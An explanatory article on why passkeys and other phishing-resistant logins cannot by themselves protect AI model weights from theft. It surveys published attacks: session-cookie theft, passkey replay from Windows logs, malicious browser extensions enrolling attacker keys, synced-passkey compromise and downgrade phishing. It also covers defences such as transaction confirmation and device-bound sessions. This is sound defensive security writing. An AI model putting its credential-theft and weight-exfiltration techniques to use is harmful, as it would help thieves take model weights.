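# What phishing-resistant authentication cannot stop in protecting AI model weights

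## How strong login works and what lies between it and the weights

Phishing-resistant authentication logs a user in with a cryptographic key instead of a password. The key signs a fresh random number together with the site's address, and the result works only on that site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. Passkeys and hardware security keys both work this way. A passkey is the login credential itself, and its private half can be stored on a security key, a computer or a phone, or synced between a user's devices. At a company that builds AI models, the things behind the login include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Many systems sit between the login page and the files that hold the weights, and most of them never use the passkey.

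### What a thief would be copying

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are the weights, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer. A 2024 study of weight theft by the US research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. These are 2024 figures for old models, but running a model costs so much less than training one that the exact figures hardly matter.

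A thief who runs a stolen copy on their own machines also avoids the filters and monitoring of the developer's service. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access or recall the copy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), an account of the company's IPO prospectus.

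Their size is the one thing that makes weights awkward to steal. RAND's study assumes that the most advanced models take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, which gives a defender time to notice.

Copies of the weights sit in several places. The training cluster, a large group of linked machines, holds the model while it learns and saves versions of it. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, need the weights in memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights inside the memory of such servers, notes that inference, unlike training, spreads over rented processors, shared data centres and scattered locations, and that the same version of a model stays in place through millions of requests. Some of those locations belong to other companies. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*,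 an analyst describes Anthropic's computing as spread across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. That doesn't establish where Anthropic keeps its weights, but a server must load a model to run it, so a partner's data centre that serves a model must hold the weights in some form.

Researchers who study weight theft often assume the attacker is already inside one of these servers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has broken into an inference server and can read unencrypted weights, but can't carry them out on a USB drive and so must send them over the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also gives the attacker full control of the inference server, and it excludes theft through a developer's laptop and physical theft of the hardware. According to that paper, the size of the weights and the predictability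 of the model's output help the defender, while the enormous number of calls users normally make each day helps the attacker. In both papers, the attacker is already past any login page when the theft begins.

### One login with a passkey

At a hypothetical AI company, an engineer named Mara logs in at login.lab.example. Her browser and security key follow *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard that W3C, the web's main standards body, publishes for this kind of login.

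Mara enrols once with her security key, a small device that plugs into a USB port. The device generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key, for the company's login site and files the pair under the site's domain name. The private key stays inside the device, while the public key goes to the login server, which stores it with her account. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails an employee a security key that is already set up for them and sends a temporary PIN through a separate channel.

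Each later login begins with a challenge, a random value that the server generates for this one occasion. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, far too many possibilities for anyone to guess. Mara's browser puts the challenge in a short record, adds the address of the page it is actually displaying, and computes a fingerprint of the record with a standard function called SHA-256. Any change to the record changes the fingerprint. The browser passes this fingerprint to the security key along with the site's domain name. The device finds the private key filed under that name, waits for Mara to touch it or enter her PIN, and then computes a signature:

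$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(A \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(C)\big)$$

Here *k* is the private key, and *C* is the browser's record, which contains the challenge and the page's address. *A* is data from the device, including a hash of the site's domain name and a flag showing that someone touched the device. The double bar means the two pieces are joined end to end.

The server now checks that the challenge matches the one it sent, that the address is one the company uses, that the fingerprint of the domain name is right, and that the mark for the touch is there. Finally, it uses Mara's public key to confirm that the signature fits this data. If everything passes, Mara is logged in and the passkey's part is finished. According to W3C, the server then does whatever it would do after any successful login, such as setting authentication cookies.

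Such a cookie is the usual form of session token, which is data that a service issues after login and then accepts as proof of identity. Without it, Mara would have to touch her security key for every page she opened. US federal agencies follow *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The chapter *Session Management* makes continuing a session depend on possession of a secret that the service issues at login. The secret must be random, at least 64 bits long and time-limited. In its simplest form it is a bearer token, which the service accepts from whoever presents it.

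### Why a page that relays passwords fails here

*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026), a paper on the family of standards behind passkeys, cites an industry count of 892,494 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2025. Adversary-in-the-middle phishing, in which a fake page relays everything to the real site while the victim is still typing, matters most for well-defended companies.

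Suppose Mara had only a password and a six-digit code from her phone. An attacker sets up a copy of the login page at lab-login.example and sends her a link. She types her password, and the attacker's server forwards it to the real site. The real site requests the code, so the fake page does too. She types it in, and the attacker's server forwards it before it expires. The real site then sends a session token to the attacker's machine, which is the one that logged in. From then on the attacker needs neither the password nor another code. NIST excludes typed codes from phishing-resistant login because nothing ties the code to a particular connection, so an impostor can relay it.

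If Mara uses a passkey, the same attacker can still fetch a challenge from the real site and put it on the fake page, but the attack then fails. Her browser is on lab-login.example, and her security key has no credential for that name. If the fake page requests the credential for login.lab.example instead, the browser rejects the request because the name doesn't match the page's address. Even if a faulty device signed anyway, the browser's record would contain the wrong address, and the real server would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address in transit, because that would change the fingerprint and invalidate the signature.

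Mara doesn't have to notice anything for this to work. NIST defines a protocol as phishing-resistant if it keeps login secrets and usable login responses from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. Cryptographers have examined the passkey protocol with formal proofs, and Berladskyy and Aßmuth, who surveyed practical attacks and built two themselves, concluded that its claim to resist phishing largely holds. The attacks they found on the passkey login itself required either a compromised device or an attacker physically close to the victim.

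The easiest trick on their list avoids the passkey. The fake page shows a message that passkey login isn't working and offers a password box. This works wherever the real site still accepts a password, so a company gets the full benefit of passkeys only after it has disabled weaker ways to log in. From here on, we assume that Mara's company has done so.

### From the laptop to the weights

In this made-up example, Mara wants to run a test on a new model. Real companies lay out their systems differently, but the kinds of checks she goes through are common.

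Mara opens her laptop and goes to the login page of the company's identity provider, a system that checks a user's login once and then confirms that user's identity to many other services, so that they don't each need their own accounts and passwords. She touches her security key, the identity provider verifies the signature, and her browser receives a session token. This is the only step in the chain that checks the passkey.

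Next she opens the cloud console, the web page where engineers manage rented machines. The console checks a message from the identity provider stating that Mara has logged in. It can't verify her passkey itself because it has no copy of her public key. If the message is authentic, the console starts its own session and issues a second token. NIST points out that the two sessions are independent. Logging out of one doesn't end the other. If the identity provider's session is still open when the console's runs out, the provider may be able to issue a new message without a fresh login, so one touch at nine in the morning can keep Mara logged in for much of the day.

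Mara gets an access token from the console for a command-line tool and uses it to start a job on the cluster. The cluster's control software checks that the token is valid, then checks whether her team has permission to start jobs of this kind. An access token lets a program act for a user. NIST warns that it may remain valid long after the user has left, so a service shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user is present.

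The job itself has to load the weights. It presents a machine credential, which is a key or token that a program uses without a person logging in. The storage system checks the credential and whether its holder has permission to read those files. Mara doesn't need to be present or use her security key for this step.

The later checks rely on the identity provider's message, a token, a machine credential and a table of permissions. Even if strict and well run, each can treat a thief who has the right piece of data the same way it treats Mara. The company could require a new passkey login before risky actions, which would move the passkey check closer to the weights. NIST's rules already require people to log in again at intervals. But this can't work at the last link, where no person is present to touch a key.

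Permissions can do more there. RAND observes that most uses of the weights don't require full read access, and that a restricted interface can let people use a model without being able to copy it. If Mara may start jobs but may not read the files, a thief who takes over her session can't download the model directly. He would need the job's machine credential or a way to make a job send the weights out.

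### Four routes around the login

The first link is the one that a passkey defends, and each of the four main alternatives leaves the passkey's cryptography intact.

Endpoint malware is hostile software on a user's computer or phone. Once Mara has logged in, malware on her laptop can copy her session tokens or send commands through her open session. Newer methods that tie a token to one device make a copied token useless elsewhere, but the malware can still work from the laptop itself.

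A compromised identity provider is dangerous because the other services check only its messages, not Mara's key. An attacker who can forge those messages can impersonate any employee. An attacker with administrator access to the provider may not need to forge anything, since he can enrol his own passkey on Mara's account.

An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor. If Mara decides to take the weights, or someone bribes or threatens her into doing it, every check in the chain correctly lets her through, because she is Mara and she has permission.

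A supply-chain attack comes through software, equipment or a vendor that the company already relies on. Malicious code in a library that Mara's job loads would run inside the cluster that holds the weights, using the job's machine credential, without going through a login page. The same code on her laptop would be endpoint malware.

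## What the standards and security proofs guarantee

All four routes leave the passkey's cryptography intact because it has a narrow purpose. The standards define that purpose quite precisely and list the conditions that the laptop, the server and the enrolment must meet for the guarantee to hold. An attacker who can make one of those conditions false doesn't need to break any cryptography.

### The definition of phishing resistance

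The earlier definition, which requires the login protocol itself to keep secrets and usable responses from an impostor, comes from NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same 2025 guidelines. How the victim reached the fake site doesn't matter, so a manipulated search result counts as phishing, just like a link in an email.

The only attacker in this definition is an impostor server. The definition doesn't cover an attacker who has malware on the victim's laptop or one who never interacts with the victim, so a login method can meet it in full and do nothing against either.

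Passkeys meet NIST's requirement for phishing resistance through verifier name binding, which ties the response to the site's name. The US government's PIV smart cards use channel binding, which ties the response to one particular encrypted connection. NIST considers channel binding more secure. A browser uses a certificate to check a site's name, so an attacker who obtained a false certificate for login.lab.example and could redirect Mara's traffic could run a fake page under the real name, and her key would sign for it. With channel binding, the attacker couldn't use that signature, because it would be tied to Mara's connection with the fake page and not to his own connection with the real server. Berladskyy and Aßmuth built an attack of this kind on passkeys, though they first had to alter the victim's browser so that it trusted their certificate.

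NIST's strictest login level, AAL3, requires phishing resistance and a private key that can't leave its hardware. This rules out synced passkeys, because syncing copies the key. NIST also requires a deliberate act by the user for each login, such as pressing a button, to make it "more difficult" for malware to use the key unnoticed. Malware can still do so by waiting until the user expects to touch the key anyway.

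### What NIST requires after the login

After login, NIST's rules cover the session secret and mostly limit how long and how widely a stolen one would work. They require that no intermediary between the service and the user's device can obtain the secret. A secret that works for whoever presents it should not survive a restart of the browser or computer, and scripts on the page should not be able to access session cookies.

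A session ends after a fixed period or after a period without activity, whichever comes first. The inactivity limit is meant for a user who has walked away from an open laptop. It does little against an attacker who is actively using a stolen session, because any activity resets it. The attacker can keep the session alive until the fixed period ends.

NIST allows but doesn't require the newer methods that tie a session to one device, some of which also keep the secret in protected storage. Monitoring a session for signs of fraud is optional too. NIST warns against compensating by asking for the key all the time, because people who constantly have to log in look for workarounds, such as software that remembers their PIN.

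### What the designers assume

The current version of W3C's standard for passkey logins, Level 3, was published on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. In the May 2026 candidate text, W3C describes passkey logins as resistant to attackers who sit between the user and the site, assuming the user enrolled securely and the device keeps the private key secret. W3C also warns that malicious code running on the site's own pages can invalidate every guarantee the standard offers. In an example from Helme's *XSS is deadly for passkeys*, a script that an attacker has slipped into the genuine page may be able to enrol the attacker's passkey on the victim's account without the victim seeing anything, while the site records a normal enrolment.

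W3C concedes that its text has no detailed security considerations and refers readers to an analysis by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind FIDO2. A later edition of that analysis (FIDO Alliance, 2022) lists sixteen security goals and six assumptions. Two of the assumptions matter most for a company guarding model weights. The first is that the user's device and the applications involved in the login act as trustworthy agents of the user, which is false if the device has malware. The second is that the company's computers that process the login act as trustworthy agents of the company, which is false if the identity provider is compromised.

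The FIDO Alliance says it offers "only very limited guarantees" if malicious code runs on the user's device. A hostile program can trigger the use of any key the device holds, though the user must still touch the security key or enter a PIN. The private key stays secret, so a user who removes the malware may regain full control of the passkey. This is an advantage over a password, which the thief would still know after the malware was removed.

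The key sits in separate hardware, but it relies on the browser to report which page the user is on. According to Emil Lundberg, one of the standard's editors, if something gives the key the genuine site's name on an attacker's behalf, the key signs the correct name and the server accepts the result without detecting a problem. He thinks letting the server contact the key directly would be worse, because an attacker could then make a login request appear on the victim's device without luring the victim anywhere. He points to organised fraud against BankID, a Swedish login system that had this weakness.

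The same FIDO Alliance analysis sorts attacks into six classes. Phishing is in the first class, and attacks on sessions the user has already opened are in the fourth. Success in any one class is enough to impersonate the user. The analysis also predicts that attackers will probably turn to another class once defences against the first are common. This is not a measurement, but it shows that the standards' designers expected this shift.

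### What the formal proofs add

A security proof for a protocol shows that an attacker with specified powers can't cause a specified outcome, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. This is much stronger than testing because it covers every attack the proof's model can express, but it doesn't cover attacks outside that model.

Researchers have repeatedly analyzed FIDO2 with formal methods. *CTRAPS* (2024), a paper on attacks against the link between computer and security key, lists this research, including work on privacy, key revocation and quantum-resistant cryptography. None of that work covers the attacks in *CTRAPS*, in which a program impersonates a legitimate client or exploits confusion between the commands a key accepts. These attacks work regardless of which cryptographic algorithms FIDO2 uses.

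The earliest proofs also relied on narrow assumptions. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) reports that the first formal analysis of FIDO1, the previous generation, found the protocol secure provided that the server's identity had been checked. That analysis covered login but not enrolment, which is the step that Helme's script attacks.

Analyses that include malware give worse results. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis by Jacomme and co-authors of U2F, a predecessor of FIDO2, in which the attacker could phish, infect devices and imitate the victim's browser. An automated proof tool showed that U2F was vulnerable to malware that controls an attached security key. The 2023 paper on local attacks reports that FIDO2 itself is not provably secure against malware.

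These results don't contradict the favourable ones. Hackenjos and colleagues use a model that goes back to the computer scientists Dolev and Yao. In it, the attacker can read, change, block and replay every message on the network but can't forge a signature without the key. Such a model includes an infected laptop only if the researchers write a rule for it. Without that rule, a proof that FIDO2 defeats a hostile network is still correct, but it doesn't apply to Mara's laptop.

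### One signature at one moment

If all the assumptions hold, a valid signature lets the server conclude that someone holding Mara's key has just taken part in this login. The signed data does not describe anything that happens after the login.

Suppose Mara logs in at 9:00, and at 9:40 the server receives a request with a valid session token to copy a saved version of the model. The request may have come from Mara, acting honestly or not, from malware on her laptop, or from a thief who copied the token. The signature from her 9:00 login is the same in each case.

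W3C's standard covers only authentication, which establishes who is making a request. It leaves authorization, which determines what that person may do, to each company. If a company lets 300 engineers download the weights, a thief can target any of their 300 accounts. Moving all of them from passwords to passkeys makes each account harder to take over but doesn't reduce the number of accounts that can download the weights.

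### Signing each action separately

One response is to require a signature on the action itself. Hackenjos and colleagues distinguish session authentication, in which one login covers everything the user does afterwards, from transaction authentication, in which the user confirms each sensitive action. They call relying on session authentication alone "fundamentally flawed in the presence of malware".

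Malware on Mara's laptop can steal the model even if the server asks her to touch her key before each sensitive action. Suppose she asks to copy a small test model to a colleague's folder. The malware changes the request to send the full model to an outside address, and the server asks for a touch. Her screen still shows the small test model, so she touches the key and unknowingly approves the theft. Banking malware such as ZeuS and SpyEye has often used this trick against customers who confirm transfers with one-time codes.

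She needs to see the details on a screen that the malware doesn't control. In FIDO2D, a scheme by Hackenjos and colleagues, she uses two devices, such as a laptop and a phone, each with its own key. She enters the request on the laptop, which signs a challenge from the server. The server sends the details and a second challenge to her phone only after the laptop has signed. She checks that the details match what she intended and confirms, and the phone signs both together. The server acts only if both devices' signatures are valid. Because the laptop must sign first, a stranger can't make requests appear on her phone in the way Lundberg describes.

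The team modelled the scheme in Tamarin, a program that checks such proofs, using 13 rules for what users, servers and attackers can do. The main property is this:

$$\mathrm{Complete}(u,s,t)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Begin}(u,s,t)\;\lor\;\big(\mathrm{Comp}_1(u,s)\land\mathrm{Comp}_2(u,s)\big)$$

If server *s* completes transaction *t* for user *u*, then either the user began that same transaction or the attacker has compromised both of the user's devices. A second property rules out replay, so one request from Mara can't produce two copies. The Tamarin prover verified both properties against a strong attacker, who controls the network, can phish users successfully, and gets the private key of any device he infects.

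It also assumes that neither device was infected at enrolment, that messages from the server to the devices are authentic, and that Mara compares the details. The last assumption is the weak one, since user studies suggest that people don't always compare them. When the team modelled a user who confirms without looking, the property failed because malware on the laptop could alter a request she had begun. The scheme still withstood an infected phone combined with phishing.

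The scheme has two limits that matter particularly for weights. First, it protects the decision to release data but not the data after release, so if Mara approves a genuine download to an infected machine, the malware can read the downloaded data. Second, it can't stop Mara if she is the thief, because she will confirm the download on both screens. Stopping her requires multi-party authorization, a rule that a second person must also approve, which changes permissions rather than improving the login.

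### What this would cost a research team

Hackenjos and colleagues recommend their scheme for bank transfers, health records, short public posts and server administration. Most of these involve details short enough to check on a phone. Their server example is a change to a domain's settings, where the user checks a name, a record type and a value.

Research jobs are harder to check. A training or evaluation job may consist of thousands of lines of code plus a long configuration, and a phone could show little more than the job's name and a fingerprint of the code. Mara can't tell from a fingerprint whether any line sends the weights to an outside address. The paper requires details that are self-explanatory or that the user can compare with a value they know is right, and most research jobs have neither kind.

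If Mara started 80 jobs a day and spent 20 seconds checking each one, she would lose almost half an hour. The bigger problem is that she would probably stop checking. Hackenjos and colleagues warn that too many confirmations cause fatigue and drastically reduce the benefit. NIST has already withdrawn its approval of one kind of login prompt because attackers sent repeated requests until some users approved one just to make them stop.

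So transaction authentication suits a short list of rare actions, such as exporting weights, changing who may read them or enrolling a new passkey. The list must also include switching the protection off, because an attacker would otherwise do that first. Even for these few actions, a company would have to build much of the system itself. The FIDO Alliance names transaction confirmation as the remedy for misuse of open sessions and lists it among the measures available for web logins. But by the time the Alliance published that list, W3C had already dropped the relevant extension from Level 2 of its standard, as Hackenjos and colleagues point out. They had to write their own phone app and extend the server software.

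### When other ways in remain open

The proofs describe a server that accepts a user only after a valid signature. Many real servers also accept other methods, such as an old password for a few accounts or a recovery code for people who have lost their keys. The proved property is false for such a server, since an attacker can get in without a signature, and the login is only as strong as the weakest method it accepts. Mara's imaginary company has disabled its weaker methods, but it still needs a way to restore her access if she loses her security key.

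W3C's standard leaves each site to decide how users recover from losing a key. It defines no way to back up a private key, but advises sites to let users enrol several keys so that a spare can replace a lost one. This is safer than relying on saved recovery codes, which NIST classes as look-up secrets. Such codes are not phishing-resistant and can be as short as six digits. An attacker can use a fake page to collect one and relay it to the real site, just as with a code from a phone.

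A thief who gets through account recovery can enrol his own passkey. He can then log in with a valid signature from a properly enrolled key, and the security proofs still hold for that key. The FIDO Alliance acknowledges that a key is initially no stronger than the identity check at registration. Synced passkeys also depend on the provider that copies the keys and on how carefully it checks a person who wants to add a new device.

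Older login methods can show an attacker which employees to target first. W3C describes a site that asks for a username, then requests a passkey for some accounts and a password for others. An attacker can enter a list of employees' usernames and learn which of them still lack a passkey before sending any phishing messages.

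## Laboratory attacks on devices and sessions

Researchers have attacked passkey-protected accounts at most of the points the proofs don't cover. In nearly all of their experiments, the attacker's code is already running on the victim's computer, usually with no more rights than the victim has. This gives the attacker a large advantage, and the researchers mostly don't address how the code would get there.

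### Copying a session token

In the simplest attack, malware copies Mara's session cookies from her laptop after she logs in. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in Google's announcement *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that no software-only method reliably prevents this on any operating system, because sophisticated malware can read the same files and memory as the browser.

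In *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, Yadav and Seamons set up a Facebook account that required a password and a security key, and chose to have the site remember the browser. They then logged out and copied one cookie, valid for about two years, to a browser on another computer, where they could log in with only the password. A company that has abolished passwords wouldn't have this exact problem, but if a "remember this device" option relies on a plain cookie, a thief who copies the cookie can make another computer pass as the remembered device.

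Tokens like these are bought and sold. According to the FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025), they have significant resale value when they last a long time and work from another machine. Ackerman and colleagues name LummaC2, a malware family that harvests them for resale.

A passkey signature should work for only one login. Grafnetter (2026), in *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks*, a white paper from the security firm SpecterOps, found that Windows 11 wrote complete passkey responses into a system log. Any ordinary user of the computer could read the log, and members of certain groups could read it over the network. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, accepted the same response a second time, for up to ten minutes after issuing the challenge. Together, the two flaws let him log in from another computer as a privileged user of Microsoft's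 cloud services. The login satisfied rules requiring phishing-resistant authentication, and Microsoft's monitoring products raised no alert in his tests.

This attack didn't need malware on the victim's account. If a cloud administrator had logged in on a shared workstation, a colleague with an ordinary account on that machine could have read the log and used the administrator's privileges.

Microsoft had designed its challenges as signed, time-limited tokens that its servers could check without keeping a list of used ones. Grafnetter attributes this choice to scale and performance. In May 2026 Microsoft began checking a counter that security keys increase with every use, which exposes a repeated response. A Windows update on 14 July cut the signatures in the log to a harmless fragment. Some passkeys always report a counter of zero, including some in Windows Hello, the Windows feature that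 unlocks a key with a face, fingerprint or PIN. For those passkeys, Entra ID could still accept a repeated response if an attacker captured one some other way.

Microsoft made these mistakes despite helping to write the passkey standard, so smaller organisations have probably made similar ones. Jannett, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested 103 websites with 15 types of attack in *The State of Passkeys*. Critical flaws on 18 of the sites let them take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock users out. At least one high-severity attack worked on 53 sites. The software a company uses to check its engineers' passkeys may have similar flaws.

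### Acting inside an open session

An attacker can also work through the victim's browser without taking the token. Yadav and Seamons built a malicious browser extension, an add-on that can read and change the pages a user visits, for Chrome and Firefox. They tested their attacks on ten sites that accept security keys, including GitHub, Dropbox and Cloudflare. Their paper describes seven attacks. One assumes that the attacker has cloned the victim's security key. Another, which forces the use of a weaker signature algorithm, remained theoretical because all ten sites accepted only algorithms that are hard to break.

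In the attack most useful to a patient thief, the extension enrols the attacker's own key on the victim's account in the background while the victim is logged in. Once the key is added, the attacker no longer needs the extension or the victim's session. Four of the ten sites asked for no further proof before adding a key, five asked only for a password, and the last allowed just one key per account. Six sites sent no notice that someone had added a key.

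In a second attack, when the victim logs in to one site, the extension starts a hidden login to another and gets the victim to touch the key for that one too. The second account can be one the victim never opens on that computer. A separate strong password would have kept that account safe, so Yadav and Seamons conclude that passwordless login is riskier here than passwords were. If Mara plugged her work key into an infected home computer to check a trivial account, she might approve a login to her company's identity provider.

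The browser shows the name of the site requesting the touch, and the researchers tested whether people read it. In the laboratory, 19 participants logged in to GitHub, but the extension first raised a prompt for chase.com, a bank. All 19 touched the key for both prompts. One noticed the bank's name but continued, and two more noticed it only when they repeated the task after the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. In another task, three of 20 participants spotted an extra key on the account's settings page. In a separate online survey, the researchers showed 80 people an inbox with two identical notices of a new key. None of them recognised an attack, although they had been told that half of the accounts had some malicious activity.

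These samples are small. Only 32 of the 80 survey participants used security keys, and the laboratory participants were students using test accounts, so they had nothing of their own at stake. But the researchers had told participants to watch for attacks, which people at work usually don't do. It seems safe to conclude that a company can't rely on its staff to notice this kind of attack, but not that 19 of 19 engineers would fall for it.

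Yadav and Seamons examined the permissions that extensions in Chrome's store request to see how many could do the same. They found that 105,381 of 211,026 had enough permissions to carry out the attacks, and that 404 of these had more than a million users each. Elsewhere in the paper they give 115,881 of 246,345, from data collected in January 2021, which is also about half. Most of these extensions presumably have legitimate reasons for their permissions, so the figure is best read as a count of targets. An attacker who took over any one of them could reach the logins of everyone who had installed it.

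Whether this counts as a weakness of passkeys is disputed. In August 2025 the security company SquareX demonstrated a malicious extension that swaps in the attacker's keys during enrolment, and advertised it as a major passkey vulnerability. Biometric Update's *Passkey defenders push back on cybersecurity vulnerability claims* reports that some observers consider such claims spurious. They have a point, since the passkey standard assumes a trustworthy browser. When Yadav and Seamons shared their results with the key maker Yubico and with Firefox, their attacks also fell outside the threat model. A company that guards model weights still has to control its browser extensions.

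### Misusing an unlocked key

The other main group of attacks in Grafnetter's paper relies on the ability of any Windows program to ask the operating system for a passkey signature, which isn't a bug that Microsoft can simply fix. A browser fills in the site's name from the page it is displaying, but a program that calls Windows directly can supply any name. The attacker starts a login on his own computer, and malware on Mara's laptop passes the challenge to Windows. She sees the usual Windows dialog, and if she touches her key, the attacker receives a signature that the real site accepts.

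The attacker needs code running under Mara's ordinary account and one careless touch. To get the touch, Grafnetter first tried to lay a false prompt over a real one, but Windows blocked this because it handles only one passkey request at a time. It worked better to have the malware wait for a genuine login to finish and then raise its own prompt, which looks like a routine retry. If the victim dismisses it, the malware can raise it again until the challenge expires. Grafnetter gives no approval rate, but says that several of his colleagues, who are security professionals, admitted to confirming such prompts by reflex. He also cites a 2024 study by Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, in which roughly 95% of participants approved a request hidden behind a deceptive screen overlay.

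The malware can also be on a remote machine. If Mara connects from a clean laptop to a remote Windows machine, Windows by default forwards the remote machine's passkey requests to her laptop, so malicious code on the remote machine can request a signature from her key. Only some versions of Windows label the prompt as coming from a remote session.

In *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence*, Dirk-jan Mollema, a researcher who specialises in Entra ID, describes an attack that starts with code running in a user's unlocked Windows session, again without administrator rights. The private key can't leave the computer's security chip, but Windows let his program use it to sign without asking for a PIN, face or fingerprint, apparently because Windows relied on data cached from the earlier unlock. He could then log in as the user from another computer. Entra ID treated this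 as fresh, phishing-resistant authentication, so he could add further passkeys to the account. Microsoft left the behaviour unchanged. Mollema regards it as more or less a consequence of how Windows Hello for Business, the corporate version, works.

These two results suggest that a separate security key is safer than one built into the laptop, at least on Windows. To obtain a signature from a separate key, malware still has to get somebody to touch the key. That is a weak obstacle, given the user studies, but Mollema's attack did not require a touch.

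Synced passkeys give malware more opportunities for attack. Unit 42's *Pass the Passkey* describes three attacks on the passkeys that Google's password manager syncs for Chrome users on Windows. Google keeps the private keys encrypted and signs with them in an isolated part of its cloud when a device it trusts sends a request. All three attacks begin with malware on such a device, and none needs administrator rights at that stage.

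- In the first attack, the malware imitates Chrome and gets Google's cloud to sign a login without the user doing anything. This fails where a site requires a PIN or biometric check and verifies that it took place. eBay required the check but didn't verify it until Unit 42 reported the problem.
- The second attack forces Chrome to register the device again, and the attacker then registers a verification key of his own. From then on he can pass the PIN or biometric check from his own computer, even when the victim's is switched off.
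- The third goes after the master key that protects all of the user's synced passkeys. Chrome briefly holds it in memory when a device registers again. Whoever copies it can decrypt every existing passkey and every future one, and Google had no way to replace the master key. Google did stop Chrome from also writing it to a log.

NIST's strictest level rules out synced passkeys, and these attacks are a good practical reason for the rule. Passkeys that other software generates on the computer have a similar weakness. In one of two experiments, Berladskyy and Aßmuth replaced the victim's copy of KeePassXC, a password manager, with an altered version that enrolled a key they had chosen in advance. They used that key to log in to the victim's Google account. A company can refuse such keys by requiring attestation, a signed statement of the make and model of the device that generated the key. Grafnetter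 recommends this for high-value accounts.

### Pushing the user to a weaker login

Of these attacks, only the downgrade attack works without malware or any access to the victim's computer. The previous sections described a version in which a fake page pretends that passkeys aren't working. Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down*, a 2025 demonstration against Entra ID, is more convincing because the genuine service downgrades the login.

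Entra ID doesn't support passkeys in some browsers, such as Safari on Windows. The attacker's server, relaying between Mara and Microsoft, presents itself as one of these browsers. Microsoft's login page then returns an error and offers other methods, such as a code from an app. The fake page shows Mara the error and the other methods. When she signs in with one of them, the attacker collects her credentials and the session cookie, as in ordinary relay phishing.

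The attack works only if the victim follows a link and the account still has a second way to log in. According to Proofpoint, most administrators keep one for account recovery. An earlier demonstration by Smirnov, summarised by Grafnetter, achieved the same effect by removing the Windows Hello option from the login page. Proofpoint's method works against any kind of passkey that Entra ID accepts.

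Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate downgrade attacks as easy and most of the attacks that begin with malware as medium or hard. Their false-certificate attack required an altered browser and a position on the victim's local network, and they copied the messages between the two sites by hand. Because downgrades take less effort, a company should probably deal first with the fallback methods they rely on.

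### Tying a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is the main technical defense against copied cookies. When Mara logs in to a site that supports it, Chrome has her laptop's security chip generate a key pair for that session only and sends the public key to the site. The site issues a short-lived cookie. When the cookie expires, Chrome must sign a fresh challenge with the session's private key to get a new cookie. Mara doesn't have to do anything or know that this happens.

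Suppose the cookie lasts ten minutes. A thief who copies it to another computer can use it for ten minutes at most, and he can't renew it because the private key can't leave Mara's laptop. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, he could download about 75 gigabytes in that time, provided the site also cuts off running downloads when the cookie expires. Ten minutes is also long enough to enrol a new passkey if the site asks for no further proof, and four of the ten sites in the extension study asked for none.

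Malware that stays on the laptop can probably still use the session key. The key has to sign without a touch, because otherwise Mara would have to touch her security key every ten minutes, and a key that signs silently for Chrome will probably sign for other programs she runs. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), states that preventing access while the attacker remains on the device is not one of its goals. The standard also does not protect a session if malware tampered with the browser before the session was registered, because the attacker can then bind the session to a key he controls.

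The designers want to force malware to act on the victim's own device, where defenders have a better chance of noticing it. That would help a good deal if the thief had to pull a terabyte of weights through Mara's laptop. It helps less if her session lets her start jobs in the cloud, because the thief then only has to send a few short commands through the laptop, and the weights can leave from the data centre.

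Deployment of Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is still partial in 2026. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a February notice from the project behind Chrome, limited the first release to Windows and recorded no signal of support from the makers of Firefox or Safari. In April, Ackerman and colleagues announced DBSC for Windows users of Chrome 146, with macOS to follow. By 28 May it was on by default for Google Workspace users of Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other websites have to add support on their own servers. Google says that theft of the sessions it protected this way fell significantly, but it gave no figures with the claim, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or whether thieves moved to unprotected accounts.

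For a company like Mara's, the largest gap is single sign-on. Her identity provider's session may be tied to her laptop while her cloud console session is not. W3C explains that binding the console's session separately isn't enough, because most identity providers let a logged-in user open another service without asking her for anything. Malware with brief access to the laptop could start a new console session and bind it to a key that the attacker can take away. The draft addresses this by making the console's session use the same key as the identity provider's. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues still listed this among future improvements. Access tokens outside the browser, such as the one in Mara's command-line tool, need a different technique called DPoP, which the FIDO Alliance describes as the counterpart for applications.

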